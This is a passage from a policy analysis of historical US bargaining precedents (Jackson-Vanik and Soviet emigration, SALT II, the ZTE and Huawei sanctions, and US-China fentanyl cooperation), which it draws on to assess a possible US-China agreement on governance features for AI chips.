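Kissinger spent much of 1974 looking for a compromise. He asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to explain Soviet emigration practice and put the answers in a letter to Jackson. In return, Congress would let the president waive the amendment for 18 months, with renewals after that.

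Jackson published Kissinger's letter and his own reply at the White House on 18 October. *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, 1974) lists six assurances that Kissinger passed on. The Soviet authorities would not punish applicants or put unreasonable obstacles in their way. They would handle applications in order and without discrimination, treat hardship cases sympathetically, keep the emigration tax suspended and listen to American complaints. Kissinger set no target but assumed that emigration would rise with the number of applicants. Jackson's reply set a minimum standard of 60,000 visas a year, nearly twice the 1973 level.

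Brezhnev was furious when he met Kissinger in Moscow six days later. He said Soviet records showed only about 15,000 people who wanted to leave, and asked where he was supposed to find 60,000. He hit the table as he rejected the "gift" of normal tariffs for 18 months. Kissinger answered that he had allowed Jackson to refer to the letter in the Senate but not to release it at the White House. Two days later Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter of protest, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Gromyko wrote that the Soviet side had only described its existing practice, and that Americans were presenting the description as a set of obligations. Kissinger reported to Ford that the publicity was also damaging Soviet relations with Arab governments.

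Kissinger nevertheless advised Ford to go ahead and see what the Soviets did in practice. On 3 December, while Gromyko's letter was still secret, Kissinger testified to the Senate. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974), he said that if he claimed to have a formal agreement on emigration, the Soviet government would repudiate it immediately. He also asked politicians to stop declaring victory.

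### A smaller reward

While the senators argued about emigration, Congress was also reducing the credit the Soviet Union would receive. Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed limiting new credits to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. The Export-Import Bank had already lent the Soviet Union $469 million over at most three years, so the limit would cut annual lending by more than half. Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in credits, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

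On 18 December, with the legislation close to passing, the Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter. Kissinger learned of it over breakfast with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and lost his temper. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974), the ambassador replied that the credits on offer were "next to nothing" and that the Soviet Union had been better off in 1972. Kissinger said he had not known about the credit limit. That is only partly convincing, because he had discussed a $300 million ceiling with Dobrynin in Moscow in October. But a senator had told him on 3 December that congressional negotiators had removed such a ceiling, so he may have thought the problem was solved.

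In January 1975 the Soviet government refused to trade on these terms, and the 1972 agreement never took effect. According to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States* (1975), Jackson then sent an aide to suggest raising the limit to $1 billion, and Kissinger replied that this might not be enough. Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller also advised the Soviet Union not to increase emigration for the time being, since that would encourage the opponents of better relations. If Dobrynin's report is accurate, the administration was asking Moscow to hold back the emigration that American law was meant to obtain. However, Dobrynin was writing for superiors who would have welcomed this account.

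It is hard to say whether the publicity or the credit limit did more to end the deal. In the exchange model, publicity made the concession harder for the Soviet Union to accept, and the limit made the reward smaller. The timing suggests that publicity alone was not enough to end the deal. Soviet leaders protested privately in October but, according to Kissinger's testimony, repeated their assurances to Ford in Vladivostok in November. They broke with the deal openly only when the credit limit was about to become law. Dobrynin complained about both the limit and American interference.

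Publicity still mattered, because it meant the Soviet government could no longer comply quietly. In 1973 Soviet officials could stop collecting a tax and say they were applying their own decree, but after October 1974 any rise in emigration would have looked like obedience to an American senator. China's government could face the same problem with chips. It could present location verification as a domestic anti-smuggling measure, for instance, but not if American politicians had already called it a Chinese surrender.

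### What the emigration figures show

Soviet Jewish emigration rose and fell sharply during the decade. The figures for 1972 to 1975 come from the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, the estimate for 1976 from Shindler's *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate*, and the figures for later years from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. The early figures count visas and the later ones count departures, so small differences between them mean little.

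| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 31,300 | Trade agreement; exit tax |
| 1973 | 34,800 | End of tax collection |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Jackson's publication of the letters; new trade and credit laws |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Soviet rejection of the trade agreement |
| 1976 | about 14,000 | No trade agreement in force |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Start of Carter's presidency |
| 1978 | nearly 29,000 | Continuing arms talks |
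| 1979 | 51,320 | Signing of SALT II; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | under 22,000 | US trade sanctions |

In the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Kissinger*, Kissinger argues that emigration grew early on because of quiet diplomacy, with the White House raising the issue privately as a humanitarian matter. Emigration did grow from about 1,000 people in 1970 to more than 30,000 in 1972, before the amendment existed, although his figure of nearly 40,000 for 1972 is too high. The 42 percent fall in 1974 also fits his argument, but it does not show that the law caused the decline, since Congress passed it only in December. Kissinger told the Senate that fewer people might have applied, or that the Soviets might have been reacting to his failure to deliver the promised tariff rates.

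Supporters of the amendment cite later emigration figures as evidence that the Soviet government responded to its standing offer of trade benefits. The entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* says that emigration soared whenever the Soviet Union wanted American trade, first in 1978–79 and again under Mikhail Gorbachev, when it reached 213,042 in 1990. But in 1979 Soviet leaders also wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty, and Gorbachev relaxed many other controls besides emigration. In a 2005 study cited in Nativ Education's *Anat Zalmanson-Kuznetsov*, Lazin found that some scholars credited the amendment with drawing the world's attention to Soviet Jews, while others blamed it for hindering emigration and weakening American diplomacy.

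Official permission seems to have limited Soviet Jewish emigration more than lack of interest did. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* says that 598,100 Soviet Jews were sent invitations from Israel between 1968 and 1979, while only 228,700 left, though not everyone with an invitation would have gone. More people may also have wanted to leave. The same report lists rising antisemitism, a worsening economy and rumours that officials would stop taking applications before the 1980 Moscow Olympics. These could explain a rise in applications, but officials still had to approve them.

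The Soviet government evidently adjusted emigration to suit its relations with the United States, but nine yearly figures are too few to separate the effect of the trade law from everything else in those relations. The suspension of the exit tax is better evidence of leverage. The demand was specific, the concession came within months, and even Kissinger, who opposed the amendment, gave the pending legislation some of the credit. But the concession was small, and the Soviet government could easily reverse it. Emigration had one advantage over chip governance features as a bargaining goal, because people who left in 1979 stayed out when the numbers fell in 1980, whereas a firmware update could remove governance features from chips already in use.

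### SALT II without ratification

The Carter administration took a different approach to arms control when negotiating SALT II, a Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty to limit each side's long-range missiles and bombers. In 1978, when Cuban troops were fighting in Ethiopia with Soviet support, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said the talks should continue regardless. Carter said he was not linking the two issues, but warned that Soviet behaviour could make a treaty harder to ratify.

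Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Four days later, Carter sent it to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. After Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. In the White House's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty* (1980), his press secretary said that Carter still thought ratification was in the national security interest but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time".

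This is a clear example of hostage risk. The administration had tried to avoid linkage, but senators could still connect the treaty to Afghanistan. The invasion may not have been the only cause of the postponement. Sources in a newspaper report from that week, preserved by the CIA, disagreed about whether the treaty had already been moribund. *Delay on SALT*, in The Christian Science Monitor, observed that postponement also spared Carter a defeat in an election year.

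Yet both governments pledged to keep to the treaty's terms and largely did so for years. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, continued this policy as president while accusing the Soviet Union of some violations. He abandoned the policy in May 1986, after the treaty would have expired, and the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits that November.

International law is part of the explanation. A country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes. But that duty ends once a government makes clear that it will not ratify, so either side could have freed itself by saying so.

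Self-interest was probably more important. American forces were already below the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, so compliance required little immediate sacrifice. Each side also benefited from the other's restraint. Both could use satellites to watch for cheating without permission to inspect, and either could abandon its own restraint if the other cheated. The limits therefore didn't depend on trade or good relations. They survived even when the *Address by President Carter to the Nation* announced severe trade restrictions and a halt to licences for high-technology exports.

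The lack of ratification still mattered, because the treaty would have required the Soviet Union to eliminate about 270 missiles and bombers, and informal observance never secured that reduction. The two governments found it easier to avoid building more weapons than to give up weapons they already had.

A US–China arrangement on chips might likewise last without a ratified treaty if each government gained from it directly and could check what the other was doing. Checking would be harder than it was for SALT II, because satellite images can show a missile silo or a large data centre but not whether the chips inside the data centre are running approved firmware. To verify this, the United States would need signed replies from the chips, and China could stop those replies whenever relations deteriorated.

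## ZTE and Huawei in the first US–China trade war, 2018–2020

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, could not build its products without American chips. This put it in a much weaker position than the Soviet Union, which could reject American trade terms in 1975 because its economy depended little on American goods. When the US Commerce Department cut off ZTE's supplies in April 2018, most of the company's business stopped within a month. President Trump restored the supplies during trade talks with China, after ZTE agreed to pay a large penalty and admit monitors chosen by the US government. Huawei, a larger Chinese rival, came under similar pressure a year later but never reached a settlement.

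### The ban on ZTE

ZTE broke US sanctions by building American components into network equipment and shipping it to Iran. According to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, the American goods shipped between 2010 and 2016 were worth about $32 million. *ZTE’s Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close* (Torres 2022) recounts that during the investigation ZTE staff deleted incriminating data and lied to the company's own lawyers, who unknowingly passed the lies to the government. ZTE came forward to negotiate only after the Commerce Department restricted its American supplies in March 2016, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S*.

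According to the U.S. Department of Justice, ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to export goods illegally, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It agreed to pay $892 million and accept a court-appointed monitor. The Commerce Department also suspended a seven-year ban on American supplies to ZTE, which it could impose if the company broke the agreement.

A year later ZTE admitted that it had lied to the department again. It had said in two letters that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations, but it had paid them bonuses instead, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). On 15 April 2018 the department activated the ban. ZTE relied on Qualcomm, an American company, for the main chips in many of its phones, and had no ready substitute. In early May it announced that its major operations had ceased.

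The United States and China were then negotiating over tariffs Trump had threatened. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because China had lost too many jobs. American law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this. The next day he linked ZTE's penalty for breaking sanctions on Iran to the trade negotiations, writing that the matter reflected the larger trade deal and his personal relationship with Xi.

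### Monitors inside a Chinese company

ZTE and the Commerce Department signed a new settlement in June, and the department lifted the ban on 13 July. The new terms were harsher than those of 2017.

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $892 million | A further $1 billion |
| Held in reserve | $300 million, suspended | $400 million, in escrow at a US bank |
| Ban on US supplies | Seven years, suspended | Ten years, suspended |
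| Outside oversight | Court-appointed monitor for three years | A coordinator chosen by the department for ten years, alongside the court's monitor |

ZTE also had to replace its entire board and dismiss its senior leadership within 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, chooses the coordinator under its *Superseding Settlement Agreement* with ZTE, and ZTE pays. The coordinator has at least six staff and full access to the people, records, computer systems, facilities and technical information relevant to compliance with US export law. ZTE cannot dismiss the coordinator, and the bureau settles any disagreement between them. If ZTE breaks the terms, the bureau can take the $400 million and reimpose the ban, and ZTE has given up its right to appeal.

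Two clauses of the settlement are especially relevant to inspecting chips in China. The first lets American officials check how ZTE uses controlled American goods inside the country. Such checks normally follow an understanding between the two governments' commerce ministries, but the settlement exempts ZTE's transactions after 2 March 2017 from that understanding. The second lets ZTE withhold documents that contain Chinese state secrets, provided it tells the bureau how many there are, describes each one and confirms that it has asked the Chinese government for permission to release them. The Chinese government could therefore block the release of the most sensitive material, although the United States would know that documents had been withheld.

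The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) said the team would monitor ZTE in real time and that the measures were the strictest the department had ever obtained. The first coordinator was Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor. Li's South China Morning Post profile, *Meet the legal watchdog who's keeping ZTE in line*, called him the most powerful man at ZTE.

It is hard to tell what the team has achieved, because it reports to the bureau and ZTE's management, not to the public. Torres, a trade lawyer, argues that monitorships improve corporate behaviour and notes that ZTE completed its court probation in March 2022, after the judge had extended it by two years. This is weak evidence, because the probation ended about a week after a hearing on alleged visa fraud by a former ZTE research director, and the judge encouraged the government to pursue any reasonable charges, especially over exports.

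In December 2025 the Commerce Department was reviewing whether ZTE had broken the 2018 settlement, according to *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025). The review arose from a Justice Department investigation into foreign bribery. The most recent suspected bribery dated from 2018, so even a finding against ZTE would reveal little about the compliance team's later work. ZTE was still buying from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD, so the threat of a ban still gave the US leverage. But Freifeld and Lynch's sources said any bribery settlement would need the Chinese government's approval.

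The ZTE case shows that a large Chinese technology company can accept years of outside monitoring, and that the Chinese government will allow it, when the alternative is collapse. This monitoring is much narrower than an inspection system for AI chips. The coordinator checks whether ZTE obeys US export law, and has no right to examine products outside that law or to see what ZTE's customers do with them.

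### What the United States got in return

Trump gave up the ban before China had committed to much. On 18 May China dropped an anti-dumping investigation into American sorghum, and the next day it promised to buy significantly more American goods, without naming a figure. By the end of the month the White House had decided to impose the tariffs anyway. The first took effect on 6 July, and China retaliated the same day. ZTE could buy from its suppliers again a week later.

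American officials had also hoped that China would approve Qualcomm's $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. Eight of the nine competition authorities whose approval Qualcomm needed had given it, but the Chinese regulator had still not decided when the companies' deadline passed on 25 July. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion fee. Chinese officials denied any connection with the trade dispute, which was hard to disprove because they had never formally rejected the purchase. That December the White House said that Xi was now open to approving it, but Qualcomm replied that the deal was over.

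Many senators thought Trump had made a bad bargain. On 18 June the Senate passed its annual defence bill by 85 votes to 10, with a provision that would have restored the ban on ZTE. The House bill had no such provision. The White House lobbied against the Senate's provision, and negotiators from the two chambers removed it. The final law only restricted federal agencies' use of ZTE and Huawei equipment. Congress had less control over the ZTE ban than over Soviet tariff rates in the 1970s, because the president could lift the ban alone and opponents needed a new law to stop him.

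### Huawei from the Entity List to the chip rules

Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and, like ZTE, faced American charges over business in Iran. Canadian police arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the United States' request in December 2018. Trump soon said he would intervene in the case if that helped him get a trade deal.

On 15 May 2019 the Commerce Department announced it was adding Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List, so American companies would need a licence to supply them. The official reason was the Iran case. But trade talks had just broken down, and Trump had raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods five days earlier. The following week he called Huawei very dangerous and said it might be part of a trade deal.

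Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Osaka on 29 June. Trump said that American companies could sell to Huawei again where this posed no great national security problem, and that China would buy large amounts of farm produce. Within two weeks he was complaining that China was not buying it. But Huawei also stayed on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department did not issue the first licences under the new policy until November.

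The listing covered American exports, so it did not stop Huawei from designing many of its own chips and having them made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. In May 2020 the department began requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology or software. In August it extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

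In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and software without a licence between 2020 and 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). US export rules applied even though the goods never entered the United States, according to a Chinese legal commentary, 张 (2026), *德国博世因向华为供货被美国罚了4700万美元*. For nine of the sensor models, they applied because a machine used to make the chips was a product of controlled American technology, although its supplier was not American. Bosch's compliance staff had wrongly assumed that goods with less than 25 percent American content were exempt.

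The 2020 rules hurt Huawei badly, and its revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021. But the cut-off was never complete. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved 113 licences for suppliers to sell goods worth $61 billion to Huawei.

### Phase One and its missing purchases

The two governments signed the Phase One trade agreement on 15 January 2020, after the Osaka promise and before the new chip rules. China made commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer, farm trade and finance. The United States cancelled one planned round of tariffs and halved another. None of the provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025) concerns Huawei or export controls.

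American officials said Huawei was a national security matter and did not belong in the trade talks. A settlement would also have been difficult in practice because prosecutors had charges pending against the company and members of both parties had criticised Trump's offer in Osaka. China signed the trade deal without a settlement for Huawei, presumably because it valued the tariff relief and expected more talks.

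Keeping Huawei out had one advantage, because a Phase One agreement that also promised the company relief would probably not have survived August 2020. The agreement's section on disputes, as quoted by the law firm Baker Botts, states that it aims to keep trade disputes from affecting other parts of the relationship. China stayed in the agreement when the United States tightened the chip rules in 2020, and negotiators from both countries reaffirmed their commitment to it in August, a week after the broader rule came out.

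China nevertheless failed to keep its most measurable promise, which was to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared the promise with American export figures and found that China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had committed to buy, or 57 percent (The Jakarta Post, 2022). Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have been $302.4 billion, so China bought none of the additional $200 billion. It came closest on farm goods, buying 83 percent of what it had committed to, according to the South China Morning Post. The shortfall on Bown's totals was 43 percent. The Congressional Research Service gives it as about 57 percent, which on those totals is the share China bought.

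Bad faith does not account for all of the shortfall. The pandemic disrupted trade and stopped most travel, and the Congressional Research Service also cites China's effort to find other suppliers of food and energy. In 2026 Bown told Semafor that the commitments had been "completely unrealistic". China's failure to meet them is therefore weak evidence of whether it would keep a realistic agreement.

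The US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, had promised that enforcement would have "real teeth" (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). An unresolved complaint would pass quickly to Lighthizer and his Chinese counterpart, with no independent judge. If they could not settle it within 90 days, the complaining government could impose a proportionate penalty, such as a tariff. The other government could not retaliate against a penalty imposed in good faith. If it thought the penalty was in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement.

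The United States never used this procedure to punish China for the purchases it failed to make. It opened an investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. The threat of new tariffs was weak partly because most of the earlier ones were still in place, covering about $370 billion of Chinese goods. American importers were already paying those, and more tariffs would have hurt them further and put at risk the promises China was keeping. As in the enforcement model, the size of the package gave the United States reason to complain but keep the deal.

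### American strength or negotiable enforcement

The ZTE case is the best evidence in this period that cutting off supplies can change a Chinese company's behaviour. Restrictions in 2016 led ZTE to negotiate. The 2018 ban stopped its operations within weeks and secured inspection rights that the Chinese government would have been very unlikely to grant in a trade negotiation. On this reading, Trump's intervention did little harm, since ZTE still paid more and accepted closer supervision than in 2017, and if it had gone bankrupt there would have been no company to monitor.

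The opposite reading is that China learned to appeal to the president against American enforcement. Xi's appeal brought relief that ZTE's lawyers had not won, and the United States got very little from China in return. Trump's remarks about Meng and his promise in Osaka gave Chinese leaders more reason to think that legal and security measures might be open to bargaining. If so, later penalties would deter less, because a company facing one could hope for political relief.

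Huawei's experience fits neither reading well. Chinese leaders obtained a promise of relief for the company, but the controls then became stricter, so appealing to the president did not reliably work. The restrictions did not produce a settlement with monitors either. Huawei had its own chip designers and large stockpiles, and after 2020 it worked with Chinese factories to replace what it had lost. It now offers an alternative to Nvidia's AI chips (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Fortune that Huawei had weathered years of sanctions and still grown "remarkably" (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*).

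Supply cut-offs therefore seem to work best once, against a company that has not prepared for them. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2018, but ZTE's near collapse made the danger of relying on American suppliers much clearer. On 24 November 2026 a jury in New York convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including sanctions violations and bank fraud, and the company said it would appeal. A court could order probation with a monitor, as one did for ZTE, but Huawei needs American suppliers far less than ZTE did and would have less reason to cooperate. The United States would probably have to offer relief from its controls to get governance features into Huawei's chips, and Chinese officials would remember how little the promise in Osaka delivered.

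## Fentanyl controls exchanged for tariff relief

The Chinese government changed its own fentanyl regulations at the United States' request and got, or expected, relief from tariffs or export controls in return. The ZTE settlement, by contrast, changed one company's behaviour but not Chinese law. A deal on chip features would be structured much like the fentanyl exchange, which the two governments have tried in some version three times since 2018.

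Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. American overdose deaths rose steeply after 2012, when Chinese suppliers began selling fentanyl and similar drugs to American dealers, often by post. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017 came from China.

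### The 2018 promise

Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018 and agreed to a truce in their first trade war. The White House announced that Xi would make fentanyl a controlled substance, which it called a "wonderful humanitarian gesture". It also said Trump would leave the tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods at 10 percent while the two sides negotiated, instead of raising it to 25 percent in January. It did not say that either step depended on the other.

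China's foreign ministry promised to control "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances", according to WPTV's *China agrees to make fentanyl a controlled substance after talks with US*. The wording mattered because a chemist can slightly alter the fentanyl molecule to make a new drug that a list of named drugs does not cover. UN monitors have counted 183 fentanyl-related substances with no known legitimate use, and laboratories could make thousands more. China's rule took effect on 1 May 2019 and defined the drugs by their chemical structure, so it also covers drugs nobody has made yet. A rule on AI chips would face a similar problem, since a company could rename or slightly modify a listed model.

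China kept this promise, and direct shipments almost stopped. But nine days after the rule took effect, Trump raised the tariff on the $200 billion of goods after all. In testimony published by Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, the drug policy scholar Vanda Felbab-Brown said that China had expected lower tariffs from Trump and later less strategic competition from President Biden. It got neither, and from 2020 it became much less willing to act against traffickers. Chinese officials who remember this may want relief before they order chipmakers to redesign anything.

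The trade also changed form as Chinese brokers began selling precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to Mexican criminal groups, which produced the drug and smuggled it into the United States. Many precursors have legitimate industrial uses and were not on any control list, and China said it could not prosecute people for selling them. Yet the sellers often knew who their customers were. Some sent instructions for turning the chemicals into fentanyl, and some advertised in Spanish that they could get shipments through Mexican customs. China had done what it promised in Buenos Aires, but American overdose deaths still reached nearly 108,000 in 2022.

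### Talks suspended over Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China retaliated with eight measures, which its foreign ministry listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States: one between regional commanders, one on defence policy and one on maritime safety. It suspended climate talks, as well as cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

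China suspended cooperation on drugs and climate change over Pelosi's trip, which had nothing to do with either, so this is direct evidence of hostage risk. It chose areas where the United States wanted its help and left ordinary trade alone. It kept the 2019 fentanyl rule in force but withdrew day-to-day cooperation, and Felbab-Brown says it also deliberately neglected enforcement against Chinese traffickers for the next year and a half. Similarly, a Chinese law requiring location verification might stay in force during a crisis over Taiwan while Chinese data centres stopped responding to American servers.

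The suspensions varied in length. Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks after about three months, but drug cooperation and high-level military talks did not resume until their summit in November 2023. That month, American and Chinese officials held a rare round of talks on nuclear arms control. China suspended those talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Drug cooperation survived the 2024 dispute. Weeks after suspending the nuclear talks, China announced controls on seven more chemicals, three of them closely tied to fentanyl production. China probably had more to gain from cooperating on drugs, and it had long been reluctant to discuss its nuclear arsenal, which is much smaller than the American one. Chip inspections would be more like the nuclear talks, because they would expose strategic capabilities that China would rather keep secret.

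China linked these talks to Taiwan, although no agreement had made any of them conditional on Taiwan. President Carter made a similar link when he asked the Senate to delay SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leaving Taiwan out of a chip agreement would therefore not protect the agreement from disputes over Taiwan.

One formal suspension of drug cooperation in the seven and a half years since May 2019 works out at about 13 percent a year. In the earlier enforcement example, the combined deal failed once the yearly risk passed about 3 percent. The risk does not look negligible, although a single event cannot establish a rate. Drug cooperation also resumed later, whereas the example assumed that a deal would end for good.

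### Relief for a police laboratory

The closest precedent for relaxing US export controls in return for Chinese regulation came from the November 2023 summit, where Biden and Xi agreed to restart drug cooperation. A day later, the US Commerce Department removed the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's police ministry, from the Entity List, according to Caixin's *U.S. Removes China Security Ministry Institute From Export Blacklist* (2023). China's narcotics commission said the removal also covered the National Narcotics Laboratory, according to Yang's *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'* (2023).

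The relief affected very little trade, but it was a political concession. The department had listed the institute in 2020 for alleged complicity in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and in effect it lifted that penalty in return for help with drug control. Removal also required a unanimous vote of the government departments that oversee the list, while adding a name takes only a majority, according to the Federal Register (2023). A president who promised Huawei the same relief would need all of those departments to agree.

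Felbab-Brown doubts that the concession alone brought China back. In her account, China mainly wanted to stabilise its relations with the United States. American diplomacy had also damaged China's reputation for being tough on drugs. Nearly 100 countries had joined a US-led coalition against synthetic drugs, while China stayed out. The United States had put China on its annual list of major drug-producing and transit countries, and prosecutors had charged Chinese companies with knowingly supplying Mexican cartels.

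A joint working group first met in January 2024. China promised to control exports of pill presses and to cooperate against money laundering, both of which it had long resisted. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against Hubei Aoks, a Chinese chemical company, and said that Chinese police had made arrests and dissolved the firm. In *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) takes this as evidence that China can act against particular companies when relations allow it, but not that it does so systematically.

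### The fentanyl tariffs and the Busan deal

In February 2025 Trump put a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, saying China was failing to stop the trade in fentanyl precursors, and in March he doubled it. The United States was now bargaining with a penalty it had just imposed. China retaliated with its own tariffs, controls on critical minerals and a boycott of American soybeans. Its foreign minister accused the United States of answering goodwill with tariffs, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026).

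China announced controls on two more precursors that June, and later on nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. Felbab-Brown told CNN (2025) that these were positive steps but "clever maneuvering". The United Nations had added both precursors to its own list the year before, so China already had a treaty obligation to control them. A chip negotiator could make a similar mistake by making concessions in exchange for a rule that China already intended to adopt.

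Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent, and the two sides agreed to set up a fentanyl working group, a kind of forum he had previously dismissed as ineffective, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Trump Revives China Fentanyl Talks With New ‘Working Group’ After Tariff Deal* (2025). His officials had insisted that the penalties would stay until China proved it was cracking down. Henrietta Levin, a former China director on Biden's National Security Council, said in a report carried by Club of Mozambique that the administration had made "significant compromises" by accepting a promise of talks.

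In November China began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Liu notes that exports to other countries did not need the same permission, so traffickers could still ship through a third country. The White House said China had also agreed to strict controls on some chemicals for all destinations.

In Brookings' *What will happen when Trump meets Xi?* (2026), Felbab-Brown argues that the United States made concessions twice for the same thing, because the Trump administration received controls on nitazenes and precursors that China had already given the Biden administration in late 2024. If she is right, the 2025 tariffs added little to what diplomacy had already secured, although the licences for North America were new.

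### Cooperation after the tariff ruling

China kept cooperating after the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 removed what was left of the fentanyl tariff, although the simple exchange model implies that it would stop once there was no tariff left to bargain away. It added three chemicals to its export controls in May and two more in September, bringing the total to 18. Before the September summit, Chinese courts, prosecutors and police also issued guidelines on convictions and sentences in fentanyl cases.

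Analysts disagree about how well the cooperation is working. Peking University professor Zha Daojiong is optimistic in Fulcrum's *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High*. In April 2026 the United States sent a drug fugitive back to China for the first time in recent years, and in May a joint operation led to the arrest of three Americans and two Chinese. Zha concludes that such work can continue without progress on high-level political disputes. Felbab-Brown, writing shortly before the May summit, reported that American officials considered cooperation weaker than in late 2024. At a UN meeting in March, the American delegation complained about precursors and China accused the United States of "unilateral bullying". She argued that Trump had lost leverage because the court had struck down his tariffs and he had let Biden's coalition weaken.

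China had other reasons to continue. It wanted the wider trade truce to last, and Trump could still impose new tariffs under other laws. Adding chemicals to a list also took little effort. Both extensions of the list coincided with meetings between Trump and Xi, so China may have extended it to improve relations in general. That would explain why the extensions outlasted the tariff, but it also suggests that they would stop if the summits did.

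The United States offered some recognition in return. In September 2026 it kept China on its list of major drug-producing and transit countries. But it did not include China among the four countries it found had failed to make substantial efforts, according to *Determinación Presidencial sobre países narcotraficantes* (Guarisma, 2026).

### Rules, enforcement and deaths

China has a good record of adopting controls. By mid-2025 it had controlled every fentanyl precursor on the UN list, and it has since gone further with its export licences. The effects of these rules are much less clear. The table uses figures that Liu compiled from US government data.

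| Year | Fentanyl seized by US customs (pounds, fiscal year) | US deaths from all drug overdoses | US–China drug cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11,201 | 106,699 | Fading |
| 2022 | 14,700 | 107,941 | Suspended in August |
| 2023 | 27,023 | 105,007 | Resumed in November |
| 2024 | 21,889 | 79,384 | Active working group |
| 2025 | 11,459 (first 11 months) | about 70,000 (provisional) | New tariffs, then the Busan deal |

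Seizures are a poor guide to supply, because a fall can mean either that less fentanyl is arriving or that customs officers are finding less of it. Officers found about as much fentanyl in 2025 as in 2021, although a third fewer people died of overdoses.

Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell 52 percent, from a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,400 in 2025. Researchers argued in the journal Science in 2026 that a shortage of illicit fentanyl beginning in mid- or late 2023 may explain much of the fall, and that Chinese action against precursors may have helped cause the shortage. Liu considers this plausible but unproven, because treatment, wider access to the overdose antidote naloxone and conflict within the cartels could also have reduced deaths.

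The timing of the decline in deaths is evidence against giving China most of the credit. Deaths peaked in the year to June 2023, when drug cooperation was still suspended, and China's next precursor controls did not take effect until September 2024. Felbab-Brown adds that supply measures usually take months or years to affect street sales. Renewed cooperation may have deepened the decline but is unlikely to have started it, and the 2025 tariffs came too late to have started it.

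The evidence on precursors is more direct. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled chemicals and that fentanyl producers in Mexico were having trouble getting them. But past shortages did not last. When China controlled two major precursors in 2017, producers switched to another, 4-AP. When it controlled 4-AP in 2024, online sellers began advertising substitutes, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute described earlier controls as causing short-term disruption at best.

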